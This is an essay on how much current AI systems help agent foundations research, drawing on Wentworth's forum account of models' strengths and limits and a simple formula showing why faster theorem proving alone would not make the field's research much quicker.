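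Agent foundations researchers report less help from AI than its recent proofs of major theorems might suggest, so it may not resolve the complaint that mathematical research takes too long. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum discussion that began in March 2026, the main answer was apparently Wentworth's. He wrote that his collaborator David Lorell tried to hand work to AI models at least once a day. According to Wentworth, the models were best at finding known facts and increasingly good at writing code for simple experiments. They occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new, he found them "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

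Someone later asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol were different. The reply was that testing was still under way, and that both were better at tasks that earlier models already did fairly well. AI has improved quickly at mathematics since March, so the original verdict may be too harsh now.

But agent foundations researchers spend much of their time looking for the right definitions, and a system that proves theorems needs to know what to prove. If proofs take up a share p of the work and AI does them s times as fast, the new total is

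new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Soares thought such work would need a century. If proofs were 30% of it, a machine that did them instantly would still leave 70 years. To cut the total to ten years, AI would have to do 90% of the work, including most of the search for definitions. Nobody has measured how much of the work is proofs, but this shows why, on Soares's estimate, a theorem prover alone would not have saved the programme.

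Researchers with well-stated problems can use the new AI systems sooner. ARC already relies on extensive AI assistance, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* includes funding for tools that let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work. AI has also made it more valuable to turn philosophy problems into mathematics problems, an old aim of MIRI's, because a researcher who succeeds no longer has to find mathematicians to solve the resulting problems.

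Recruiting mathematicians was never easy. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion of what mathematicians should do as AI takes over their work, one commenter said that pointing people at the alignment problem doesn't seem to work. The commenter guessed that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution, and thought that more people could work on making humans more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky hold a similar view. Whether agent foundations is too slow now depends mostly on how fast people or AI systems can find the right questions, and the AI systems that might help are also shortening the time left to do so.
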